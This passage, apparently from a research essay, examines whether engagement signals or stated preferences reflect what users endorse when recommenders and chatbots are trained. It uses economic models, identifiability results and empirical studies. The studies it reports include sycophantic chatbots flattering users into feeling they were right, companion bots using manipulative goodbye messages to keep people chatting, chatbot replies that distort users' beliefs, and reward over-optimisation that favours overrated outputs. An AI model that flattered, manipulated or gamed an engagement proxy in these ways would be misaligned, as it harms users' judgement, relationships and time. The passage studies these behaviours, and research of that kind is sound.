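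In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, so that economists could stop referring to mental states. Most economists didn't go that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but they kept using choices to measure welfare. Bernheim sets out three premises behind this practice: each person is the best judge of their own well-being, stable and coherent preferences govern those judgements, and people choose in order to benefit themselves. An economist who accepts all three can tell whether Norma is better off with a salad or a sandwich by finding out which she would choose.

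Inferring what people endorse from what they choose assumes that they know what they are choosing and choose it deliberately. These assumptions are less reliable for engagement signals. Someone who orders a salad knows what a salad is, but a user clicks a link before seeing what is behind it. Session length is the result of many small decisions, some of which the user may have made without thinking.

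### When choices mislead

People's choices can be a poor guide to their interests, most simply when they act on impulse. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. She may want the host to refill the bowl, or she may hope he takes it away. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that behavioural data over-represent impulsive reactions, especially when platforms collect the data in high volumes.

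People also act out of habit and inertia. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) reports on four companies that changed how employees joined a retirement savings plan. Six months after starting work, 25% to 43% of employees were members when they had to sign up, compared with 86% to 96% when the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out. The employees' interests are unlikely to have changed that much. Autoplay relies on the same inertia, because a video that starts by itself adds watch time from people who never decided to watch it.

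People also choose badly when they lack information. In one of Bernheim's examples, Norma prefers apples to pears, but she picks a yellow box of pears over a red box of apples because she wrongly remembers that the yellow box contains bananas. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) points out that recommender systems depend on users lacking information, since a user who knew the full value of every item wouldn't need recommendations. Chatbot users may know even less, because they often ask questions whose answers they can't judge.

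Experience corrects such mistakes only if the consequences are visible. Beshears and colleagues cite evidence that new credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and that paying a fee makes someone about a third less likely to pay it again the next month. A user who follows mediocre career advice from a chatbot gets no similarly clear sign of the mistake.

Delayed consequences cause a different problem, which Beshears and colleagues illustrate with a simple model in which people give full weight to what happens now and half weight to anything later. Suppose a student can spend Tuesday evening revising, which takes 4 units of effort and brings a benefit of 6 on Wednesday. On Monday both the effort and the benefit are in the future, so revising is worth $-\tfrac{1}{2}(4) + \tfrac{1}{2}(6) = 1$ and she plans to do it. On Tuesday the effort is immediate, so revising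 is worth $-4 + \tfrac{1}{2}(6) = -1$ and she opens an app instead. Revealed preference gives no reason to favour either of these opposite choices, but the app records only the one she made on Tuesday.

Users' behaviour may also reflect the options the system gave them. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) notes that revealed preferences give information only about choices people actually face. If a chatbot always gives long answers, its logs can't show that users would prefer short ones. People may also adjust what they want to what they can get, which is one reason *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives for considering revealed preferences an insufficient target. A developer who retrains a generator on its users' clicks is then partly measuring tastes that earlier versions helped form.

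### The two-system model

Kleinberg and colleagues use a model to show how impulse alone can mislead a platform. They assume the platform is trying to make users happy but can observe only their behaviour, so any harm comes from misreading users rather than from greed.

A user sees a series of items, such as posts or videos. The replies of a chatbot would also fit. Two systems control what she does. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. System 2 looks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as the user's real ones. Four numbers describe the situation:

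- $\bar{v}$ is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- $q$, the "span", is the probability after each item that system 2 wants to continue.
- $p$, the "moreishness", is the probability that an item appeals to system 1. If it does, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop.
- $W$ is the value of what she could otherwise have done in the time one item takes.

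Her session has two phases. In the first, system 2 is interested. Since it has a probability $1-q$ of being done after each item, this phase lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average, and each gives a net benefit of $\bar{v}-W$. In the second phase system 2 has had enough, but she can't leave until an item fails to appeal to system 1. That takes another $p/(1-p)$ items on average. They give her nothing, and each costs her $W$. Adding the phases gives the expected session length $T$ and the expected utility $S$:

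$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar{v}-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If the expression for $S$ is negative, system 2 foresees this and she doesn't open the app at all, so both quantities are zero.

Without system 1, $p$ is zero, and a longer session caused by a higher $q$ means a happier user. With system 1, the same increase in length can have quite different causes. Here are three changes to a product, with $W=1$:

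| Version | $p$ | $q$ | $\bar{v}$ | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Holds real interest for longer | 0.5 | 0.875 | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| Harder to stop | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Padded | 0.5 | 0.875 | 1.5 | 9 | 3 |

All three changes lengthen the average session by half, so an A/B test on session length would score them equally. But the first makes the user much better off, the second removes most of the benefit, and the third, padding, removes a quarter of it.

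A developer can't set $p$, $q$ and $\bar{v}$ directly. It can change features it observes, such as video length or whether a chatbot ends its replies with a question, and each combination of features produces values for the three parameters. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of achievable values the "content manifold". A platform that optimises engagement moves across this set towards longer sessions, without observing how utility changes.

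They prove that if the content with the longest sessions isn't the best for users, it must either be more moreish than the best content or have a longer span and a lower value per item. The padded version is an example of the second case, as is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

Engagement is a reasonable target if nothing on the manifold is very moreish and everything has about the same value per item. Suppose moreishness, $p$, never exceeds 0.05, the average value per item is always within 0.05 of 2, and the best content produces sessions of six items. The bound then implies that maximising engagement lowers the user's utility by at most about 0.7, out of roughly 6. Whether a real product meets these conditions is an empirical question.

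Kleinberg and colleagues remark that the party comparison breaks down because no host can engineer chips precisely to maximise how many chips the guests eat. They were describing platforms that choose from existing content, but the remark applies even more to generative models, which create new content.

### Long sessions followed by none

Suppose the developer of the original version keeps making it more moreish and changes nothing else. At $p=0.8$ the average session is nine items. At $p=5/6$ it is ten items, and the user's utility has fallen to zero. The developer has seen steady improvement up to this point, but if $p$ rises any further, the user stops coming and session length drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, engagement always peaks at the point where the user gets no benefit.

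Some moreishness can be good for people, because content that appeals to impulse is often more enjoyable too. If $\bar{v}$ in the original version were $2+p$, the user's utility would peak at 6.5 when $p$ was about 0.55, compared with 5 at $p=0$. But session length would keep rising until $p$ was about 0.90, when sessions would average more than 14 items and utility would again be zero.

Real users wouldn't all quit at once, because some have better alternatives than others. If $W$ varies between people in the model, the number of users falls gradually while the remaining users' sessions keep getting longer. Meta's measure of depth would rise, but the fall in its measure of breadth would be a warning.

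But return visits don't solve the problem. In the model, a user returns whenever she expects any benefit, so she returns to both the version worth 7 and the version worth 1. She also predicts her behaviour correctly on average, whereas someone who underestimates how long he will stay could keep returning to a product that makes him worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues also leave out a central feature of addiction, the way past use changes how a person feels with and without the product. So if users don't suddenly quit, that is only weak evidence that they are benefiting.

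*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) applies a similar model to chatbots. A student may benefit from a long conversation, while an engineer with a quick question wants a short one. A therapy chatbot that keeps validating a user's feelings may prolong the conversation and delay progress. Users can sometimes correct such a system by refusing to engage, but only if they plan far ahead.

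### Why more logs don't settle it

In this model, session lengths can't distinguish good long sessions from bad ones, however much data is collected. Suppose two products both have $\bar{v}=4$ and $W=1$, but the first has $q=0.8$ and $p=0.5$ while the second has $q=0.5$ and $p=0.8$. Sessions average six items on both, and the whole distribution of session lengths is identical because it depends on $p$ and $q$ in the same way. Yet users get a utility of 14 from the first product and 2 from the second.

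Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general result. They divide a person into a reward function, which describes what he wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and includes all his biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. A man who scrolls past midnight may want to scroll and be good at getting what he wants, may want to sleep but lack self-control, or may want nothing and act purely by reflex. Knowing exactly what he would do in every situation would not rule out any of these explanations.

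When several explanations fit the same behaviour, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails for human preferences, because the simplest explanations include one in which a person acts on reflex and one in which they always do exactly what they want. A realistic account of the person's biases is more complicated than either. It is about as complicated as an absurd account in which the person's preferences are reversed and they reliably pick the worst option. Preferring simplicity therefore tends to bring back the assumption that behaviour reveals preferences, instead of testing it.

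Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong, which behaviour alone can't supply. This still leaves room for inferring what people want, since people make such assumptions about each other all the time and often agree. For example, few would infer that a smoker who has tried to quit four times wants to keep smoking.

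Skalse and Abate (2024) reach a related result in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. When people, like the student, discount the near future more steeply than the distant future, their behaviour generally isn't enough to work out which course of action would best serve their preferences.

A different type of data can help more than more data of the same type. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking some users after a session how worthwhile it was and comparing their answers with its length. On average, answers would become more positive as sessions got longer for the version that holds real interest, but stay flat for the version that is harder to stop using. A platform could also suggest a break and see how many people leave immediately, since many of them were probably staying on impulse. But this interpretation depends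 on an assumption about what breaks do, and the survey helps only if people's answers reflect how worthwhile the session was.

### Two learning problems compared

Training on engagement and training on stated preferences use similar algorithms but ask different people different things.

| | Engagement signals | Stated preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the signal | Everyone who uses the product, with heavy users counting most | Paid annotators, or the few users who answer |
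| When | During use, or on the next visit | Usually just after reading the outputs, sometimes days later |
| About what | Whether to open, continue or return | Which output is better, as the question or guidelines define it |
| With what knowledge | The user's own situation, but often not whether the output is accurate | Time to compare or check, but often not the user's situation or how the advice turned out |
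| Cost of a careless signal | The user's own time | Very little |
| What the optimum looks like | Outputs that keep people going, up to the point where they would stay away | Outputs that look best when someone judges them, which may mean long, confident or agreeable ones |

Neither column shows what users endorse. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) models the difference by giving each item an "enrichment" value $u$, for what the user really wants from it, and a "temptation" value $v$, for its immediate appeal. In this model, people's choices and ratings both follow a weighted average, $\lambda u + (1-\lambda)v$, but the weight on enrichment, $\lambda$, is larger for ratings.

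Suppose a documentary has $u=8$ and $v=2$, and a reality show has $u=3$ and $v=9$. If the weight on $u$ is $\lambda=0.3$ for choices, the show scores higher, 7.2 to 3.8. If it is $\lambda=0.7$ for ratings, the documentary scores higher, 6.2 to 4.8. With a weight of only 0.5 for ratings, the show would still score higher, 6 to 5. Anwar and colleagues assume that ratings are more reflective because people usually think more when they rate something than when they choose it. This assumption is plausible for a film rating, but less so for a thumbs-up given a second after reading a flattering reply.

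### The case for trusting behaviour

People say they want healthy food and then order the cheap burger, or say they want independent bookshops and then buy their books online. Stafford uses these examples in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice* to explain why economists and many psychologists trust what people do over what they say. People can state a preference without giving anything up, while someone who keeps using a chatbot is at least giving up time.

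Bernheim has a more fundamental objection to relying on what people say about their own well-being. At a party, Norma says that wine would make her happier than soda, but she takes the soda because she has to drive home. Her choice reflects everything she cares about, while her answer depends on what she understands by "happy". An adviser needs the judgement people make when they weigh their concerns and choose what is best for them, rather than the one they make when choosing words to answer a survey.

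People can also describe themselves too favourably. In pilot surveys by Bernheim and a colleague, very few people rated their current happiness below 4 on a seven-point scale, although such ratings were common when they described the past. One group predicted how happy they would feel after a bad event, and another predicted how they would answer a question about their happiness after it. The second group's ratings were higher, which suggests that people expected their answers to overstate their happiness. People can also change what they mean by a given rating. Colostomy patients report being about as happy as other people, but many would pay large sums to reverse the operation. A developer who relied on the happiness scores would conclude that the colostomy had done them no harm.

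When asked what they prefer, people may also describe the person they would like to be. One of Anwar's team ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* as a first DVD from Netflix, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight with little else to do. The stated preference wasn't false, but on an ordinary evening the customer chose easier options. A service that offered only what its customers say they value might therefore have few viewers, even if many people admired it.

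A further problem for language model developers is that the people who state the preferences are often not the users. In *Learning Preferences and User Engagement Using Choice and Time Data*, Wang and Zaman (2016) asked 164 paid online workers and 42 supervised students to choose between pairs of films, musicians and other items. The workers averaged 2.11 seconds per choice and the students 3.18. The workers chose the less popular item in a pair 30% of the time and the students 21%, where random clicking would give 50%. Wang and Zaman conclude that the workers were paying less attention. The workers may also have had more varied tastes, but their faster choices make inattention a likely part of the explanation.

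Lyngs and colleagues raise the charge of paternalism through a libertarian executive in an invented dialogue at a technology company. He asks what right a few well-educated employees have to decide that poetry is better than cat videos, and says that people sometimes just want to indulge themselves. Beshears and colleagues recognise that people can choose badly, but say they would pick consumer autonomy over government paternalism without hesitation if those were the only options.

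### How well the defence holds up

Bernheim's argument for deferring to people's choices is strong, but it covers far fewer choices than engagement training relies on. He defers to people's judgements about what they want for its own sake, but to their other choices only when they understand what the options lead to. Many clicks don't meet that condition. If a user tries a blunt assistant and a warm one for a month each and keeps the blunt one, his argument gives a developer good reason to respect that choice. It gives much less reason to defer to dwell time. A user who sets a daily time limit has also made a choice, and a reward based on session length works against it.

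What people say they want can be informative even when they risk nothing by saying it. Beshears and colleagues point out that people sometimes act for show too, and that what people say helps to predict what they later do. They cite figures showing that 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit and that 41% had stopped for at least a day in the previous year while trying. Statements can also be poor forecasts. At one company, a third of the employees who thought they were saving too little planned to save more within two months, and almost none did. Their answers may still have shown what they would have been glad to have done, which matters to a developer who wants to know what users endorse and not only how they will behave.

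Paternalism is a serious objection to forbidding things, but a weaker one to changing a reward. A developer has to train the generator on something, and rewarding long sessions also pushes people in a direction they didn't ask for. Beshears and colleagues compare the role they favour to that of a doctor whose advice the patient is free to ignore. A chatbot that suggests going to bed but keeps talking if the user wants to acts similarly. The objection is stronger if the reward reflects the tastes of the company's staff and users have no alternative.

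Another fair criticism of the two-system model is that it counts only system 2's preferences, so anything a user watches after system 2 wants to stop has no value by definition. Someone who thinks that welfare consists of pleasure would count the user's enjoyment of those videos, even if the user feels that she ought to have stopped. The model shows how engagement and welfare can diverge, but only studies of real users can show how often they do.

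Bernheim doubts that there is a "true preference" for either kind of signal to measure. He thinks people combine the many parts of their experience into an overall judgement only when they have to make a choice or answer a question, and that the result can depend on the occasion. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues on similar grounds that preferences change too much with time and context to be the target for a general-purpose assistant.

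Endorsement has the same weakness, and people can be wrong even after careful reflection. The ethicist in Lyngs and colleagues' dialogue points out that someone who regrets a choice might have regretted the alternative more, and that someone with no regrets may not know what he missed. Beshears and colleagues give extra weight to the preferences of educated consumers, but warn that some education is little more than marketing or brainwashing. A companion chatbot could gradually persuade a man that his friends have never understood him. In a survey a year later, he might say, sincerely and after some thought, that his hours with it were the best part of his week, though his friends might disagree.

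## Measured gaps between engagement and what users value

Engagement and endorsement can diverge, for the reasons given above. Some studies have measured how far they do in practice by comparing what people do, or how much they want to continue, with what they say about the content or how they fare afterwards. The evidence is most limited for images, best controlled for social media feeds and most varied for chatbots.

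### Image preference scores and likes

PickScore and the Human Preference Score (HPS) are reward models trained on people's choices between generated images. Khurana and colleagues tested both on their collection of brand tweets and found that each had a correlation of only about 0.07 with likes, so each accounted for about half a percent of the variation in likes. EngageNet, the team's own predictor, reached a correlation of 0.06 even when it was trained on random numbers instead of real likes.

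PickScore's data came from people who had written a prompt and wanted an image to match it, while the likes came from people who happened to see a company's tweet. Someone who asks for a dragon over Prague will probably choose the picture in which the city looks like Prague, but a brewery's followers may like a blurry snapshot because the tweet offers free beer. PickScore and HPS also had no information about the company or the date. This can't fully explain their weaker results, because EngageNet did much better even without that information, although it had learned from likes on similar tweets.

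Tuning a generator on makers' choices would therefore optimize for a different target than tuning it on viewers' likes. The low correlation doesn't show which target is better, because nobody asked the viewers whether they were glad to have seen the pictures. The two targets overlap somewhat, since tuning SDXL on people's choices raised its predicted likes. A fairer test would be to ask the same people about the same items.

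### Twitter's timeline and the tweets people wanted

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one when they used Twitter.

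This design controls for two things that complicate most studies of feeds. Each person rated both sets, so differences between people cancel out. The chronological set also reflects whom people chose to follow, so any difference comes from the ranking and not from a taste for angry accounts. These are the main results, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Engagement-based timeline compared with chronological |
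|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Anger that readers felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness that readers felt | +0.12 |
| Readers' view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Whether readers wanted such tweets | +0.06 |
| Whether readers wanted such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own A/B tests had found that the engagement-based timeline makes people spend more time on the platform. Survey participants valued its tweets only slightly more than chronological ones overall, and valued its political tweets less. The engagement-based tweets also left them feeling more of every emotion the survey covered. The researchers had expected the ranking to leave people happier and less angry, since platforms test rankings for their effect on retention.

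Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the answers. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see such tweets, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest-scoring ones. This stated-preference timeline had less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement-based one, and fewer partisan or hostile tweets.

But the timeline based on stated preferences was also more one-sided. Almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Readers' feelings about the two sides didn't differ significantly from those under the engagement-based timeline.

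A small change to the method may fix this. With about 20 tweets and only three possible scores, many tweets must have tied, and the researchers had broken the ties at random. When they broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets instead, the timeline contained much less hostility, without showing people more tweets from their own side.

The stated-preference timeline was simulated, so the study can't show whether people would have used it less or liked it more after a month. The timeline drew on only about 20 tweets per person, half of them chosen for engagement, and there may have been few civil tweets from the other political side to choose from. Participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. They answered right after reading the tweets, so their answers are stated preferences, not endorsement.

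Angry replies may help explain why people got political tweets they didn't want. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* found that the feed of X (formerly Twitter) amplified content that conflicted with many users' values, especially Democrats' values. The paper suggests that people reply to such posts to argue with them, and the ranking learns from those replies to show more posts like them. It notes that nobody has yet tested this explanation causally.

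A feed can show less hostile content without becoming less enjoyable. Northwestern University (2026) reports an experiment that compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and one that ranked toxic posts and very frequent posters lower. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people still enjoyed the platform as much. Milli and colleagues cite work by Piccardi and colleagues, who ranked hostile posts lower on Twitter and found no drop in liking or sharing.

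### Ratings of sycophantic replies

Asking Twitter users what they wanted revealed a problem that engagement had hidden, but asking chatbot users can miss the problem too. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute as the person Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or didn't. In the third, 800 people talked to a version of GPT-4o about a real conflict from their past, and the researchers had instructed the model either to approve or to disapprove.

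After the live chats, people who had talked to the approving version rated its replies 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been right, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The imagined disputes produced larger effects, with up to a 62% increase in conviction of being right and a 28% fall in willingness to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received the sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

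A developer training on either return visits or quality ratings would therefore have favoured the sycophantic model. But the ratings weren't well informed. Participants called the sycophantic model "objective" or "fair" about as often as the other model, and they rated it before learning that the researchers had assigned its stance in advance.

The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of flattery because it included no neutral model. The disapproving version was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint), so some of the difference in ratings may show that people dislike hearing this. It is also unclear whether being less willing to apologise is always bad for the user. Outsiders had judged who was wrong in the imagined disputes but not in the real ones, so some participants in the real disputes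 may have had nothing to apologise for.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, included a neutral model, which presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In one of their studies, 500 people had short conversations with unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions, then chose the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic version received 54.6% of the choices, compared with 33% expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

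The researchers also assigned 1,364 people to use one of the three versions, or no AI, for three weeks. Users discussed personal dilemmas in which they were considering something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them. But they were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The two groups did not differ in general mood or in how much time they spent with other people.

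This is better evidence of harm than a single conversation can provide, but the harm was small and the measure was exploratory. In another experiment with 1,099 people, those who had one conversation with the sycophantic version were no more likely to blame the other person in a conflict, and no worse at taking that person's perspective, than those who talked to the neutral version. This suggests that some of the effect Cheng and colleagues found came from the disapproving model prompting people to reconsider, although the two teams measured different outcomes.

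### Thumbs-up before and after acting on advice

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Anthropic's records of conversations with its Claude assistant. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations for "disempowerment potential", meaning that they could distort the user's beliefs about reality or lead the user to hand over moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. For example, Claude might agree with someone that strangers are persecuting them, declare a partner "toxic", or write every message in a courtship. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

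To see how users rated such conversations, the team used a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. The pattern was consistent across topics, so it did not arise only because people rate relationship advice more generously than code.

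When there were signs that harm had actually occurred, ratings depended on the kind of harm. Approval was well below average when users had acted against their values. Some, for example, had sent a message that Claude drafted and then returned to the conversation to say things like "it wasn't me". Approval was also low when users seemed to have adopted a moral judgement that wasn't their own. But users who had come to believe something false, and in some cases had ended relationships because of it, gave more thumbs-up than average. Most of them still expressed the belief and showed no regret.

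The team often identified harm by the user's expression of regret, which partly explains the low ratings in those cases. They could also detect regret only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation, and a person who regrets a message may never tell the chatbot. Still, the results fit the view that ratings are more informative once people have seen and recognised the consequences.

Users appeared to prefer disempowering replies, but Anthropic's reward model neither favoured nor penalised them in a test by Sharma and colleagues. The researchers had Claude write 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts and used a standard reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, to pick the best. Choosing from more replies did not much change the share of disempowering ones.

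### Wanting to continue without liking it more

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure people get from an experience, from wanting, the drive to seek it out again. The two usually go together, but people can come to want something more while enjoying it less. Engagement signals mostly record wanting, so engagement with a chatbot could rise while users' enjoyment falls.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied 2,028 British adults who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted a Llama model's internal activity to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal and emotional topics or British politics.

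The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones. The first five outcomes use 100-point scales, and the health outcomes are in standard deviations (SD).

| Outcome | Effect of relationship-seeking |
|---|---|
| How engaging people found the chatbot | +7.4 |
| How likeable they found it | +5.4 |
| How helpful they found it | +0.2 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
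| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 SD |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 SD |

At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to four points. Their enjoyment of the warm versions had declined, while their enjoyment of the colder ones had increased. At that rate the gap would disappear after about 12 more sessions, though the trend might not continue. Developers who collect preferences from single conversations would therefore overestimate how much people will like a warm chatbot after a month.

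Sadness at the end of conversations, by contrast, rose over the month for everyone and rose faster with the warm versions, mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. Missing something doesn't make it harmful, since people also miss friends who are good for them, but here people felt less understood as the weeks passed, and their health showed no sign of benefit. The confidence interval for emotional health rules out an effect of more than about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction.

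Participants varied widely around the average. Liking and wanting rose together for 45% of them and fell together for 18%. Another 14% came to like the chatbot more without wanting it more, and 23% wanted it more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues call this last pattern a signal of dependency. They estimate that one more person will show the pattern for every 23 who use a warm version instead of a cold one, but the evidence for this is only moderate (one-sided p = 0.025). The experiment also fixed how often people chatted, so it measured how much they wanted the chatbot, not how much they would choose to use it, which is what a company would see in its logs.

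In an experiment reported in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), 1,161 people chatted with a companion bot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The bot replied to a control group with a polite goodbye and to the others with one of several messages meant to keep them chatting, which the researchers had taken from popular companion apps. After the polite goodbye, people sent 0.23 more messages and stayed for 16 seconds on average. After "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent 3.60 more messages and stayed for 98 seconds on average.

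These extra messages would count as a success under Chai's reward for longer conversations. But the researchers found no evidence that people sent them out of enjoyment. Curiosity explained much of the response to the teasing reply, while anger helped explain why people answered all the manipulative replies. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, about 75% of people repeated that they wanted to leave, and many seemed to be writing only out of politeness. In another experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app, so a company that measured retention over several months might notice harm that message counts would not show.

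### Engagement with benefit

In other studies, features that keep people talking also seem to help them, or at least do no obvious harm. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) tested chatbots that coached people to exercise. An empathetic version tended to produce better step counts, and people found it more useful and were more inclined to follow its advice. Step counts are strong evidence here because they measure something users were trying to achieve outside the chatbot.

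*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial with university students, tested a chatbot designed to support well-being. Students who used it did slightly better than the control group on loneliness and belonging, with standardised effects of 0.03 and 0.04. They also showed signs of improvement in positive mood and resilience. These results show that regular conversations with a chatbot needn't harm a person's social life.

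Chatbots also don't always form a strong habit. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants used either a companion chatbot or word games. Of the 65 people in each group who answered the follow-up survey, 14 reported that they had continued with the chatbot and 40 that they had continued with the games. The result is reassuring about that chatbot, but less so about commercial apps that people choose for themselves and that companies tune for retention. It also shows that continued use is weak evidence of value, since few people would conclude that the word games had done players nearly three times as much good.

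Surveys of people who already use companion apps are less encouraging. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed 439 users and found that those who engaged more tended to have lower well-being later, apparently because they spent less time with people in person. The pattern remained when the researchers left out the 108 who had stopped using chatbots. But these people chose to use a companion, and someone whose friendships are already fading may both chat more and feel worse. The randomised trials avoid this problem and found smaller effects or none, though they lasted weeks rather than years.

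### Signals closest to endorsement

For social media feeds, the best signal in these studies was people's answers to a direct question about each post, at least for political content. The answers identified posts that the engagement-based ranking had chosen but people didn't want. For coaching, the best signal was progress towards the user's own goal, such as walking more. None of the image studies measured endorsement, so they don't show whether likes or makers' choices are closer to it.

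For chatbots, repeated helpfulness ratings tracked users' health better than measures of attachment did. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who used warm versions found them no more helpful than people who used cold ones did, and their health was no better. People who discussed emotional topics found the chatbot less helpful than those who discussed politics did, and their emotional health was slightly worse, by 0.06 standard deviations. Yet both the warm-version and emotional-topic groups were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Flattery can still raise helpfulness ratings, since Ibrahim and colleagues' participants rated the sycophantic version more helpful, with no measured lasting benefit.

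People's ratings of advice they have acted on seem closest to endorsement when the results are easy to see. Someone who sends a message written by a chatbot may learn within an hour that it was a mistake. But if a chatbot has convinced him that his neighbours are spying on him, he may still be grateful a year later.

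## What happens when predicted engagement is pushed too far

Developers train on a reward model because it is roughly right about ordinary outputs. But training and selection favour the outputs with the highest scores, and an output can score highly either because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. The harder a developer searches for high scores, the more of the top-scoring outputs are overrated. Over-optimisation means pushing a proxy so far that it keeps rising while the real objective stalls or falls. The growing mismatch between CAIG's backgrounds and its products was an example.

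### Choosing the best of 16 replies

Suppose a chatbot writes 16 replies to a message and the developer sends the one with the highest predicted engagement, $P$. Assume that $P = V + E$, where $V$ is the reply's value to the user and $E$ is its exploitable appeal. Exploitable appeal is everything else that raises the score, such as flattery, a teasing last line or an error in the reward model. Both are normally distributed with mean 0, and the standard deviation is 1 for $V$ and $s = 2$ for $E$.

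The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies 1.77 standard deviations above the average, on average. A developer who could see $V$ directly would therefore give the user an expected value of 1.77. A developer who sees only $P$ gets the same advantage in $P$, but only part of it carries over to $V$. If $\rho$ is the correlation between $V$ and $E$, the expected value of the chosen reply is

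$$\mathbb{E}[V] = 1.77 \times \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(V,P)}{\mathrm{SD}(P)} = 1.77 \times \frac{1+\rho s}{\sqrt{1+s^2+2\rho s}}$$

If value and appeal are independent, $\rho$ is zero and the expected value is $1.77/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.79$. The user gets less than half of the possible benefit but still does better than with a random reply, which is the basic argument for training on a noisy signal.

Now suppose the user asks whether her business plan is any good. The frank replies are the most useful and the least pleasing, so value and appeal have a correlation of, say, −0.6. The expected value of the chosen reply is then $1.77 \times (-0.2)/1.61 \approx -0.22$. She would have been better off with a random reply, even though the chosen reply's predicted engagement is 2.8 points above average.

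Selection does harm when the numerator is negative, which happens when

$$\rho s < -1$$

A correlation can't be lower than −1, so this requires $s$ to be greater than 1, meaning that appeal must vary more than value. With $s=2$, the correlation must be below −0.5, and with $s=4$ it must be below −0.25. The condition also applies to reinforcement learning. Under the same assumptions, the KL-penalised solution given earlier changes the average value by $(1+\rho s)/\beta$, so with $s=2$, a correlation of −0.6 and $\beta = 0.1$, the average value falls by two standard deviations.

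An average over all conversations can hide the damage. If value and appeal are independent in 90% of conversations and have a correlation of −0.6 in the other 10%, where users ask about a business plan, choosing the best of 16 responses still raises average value by 0.69. The developer would see a clear improvement even though advice about business plans got worse on average.

### How a gain turns into a loss

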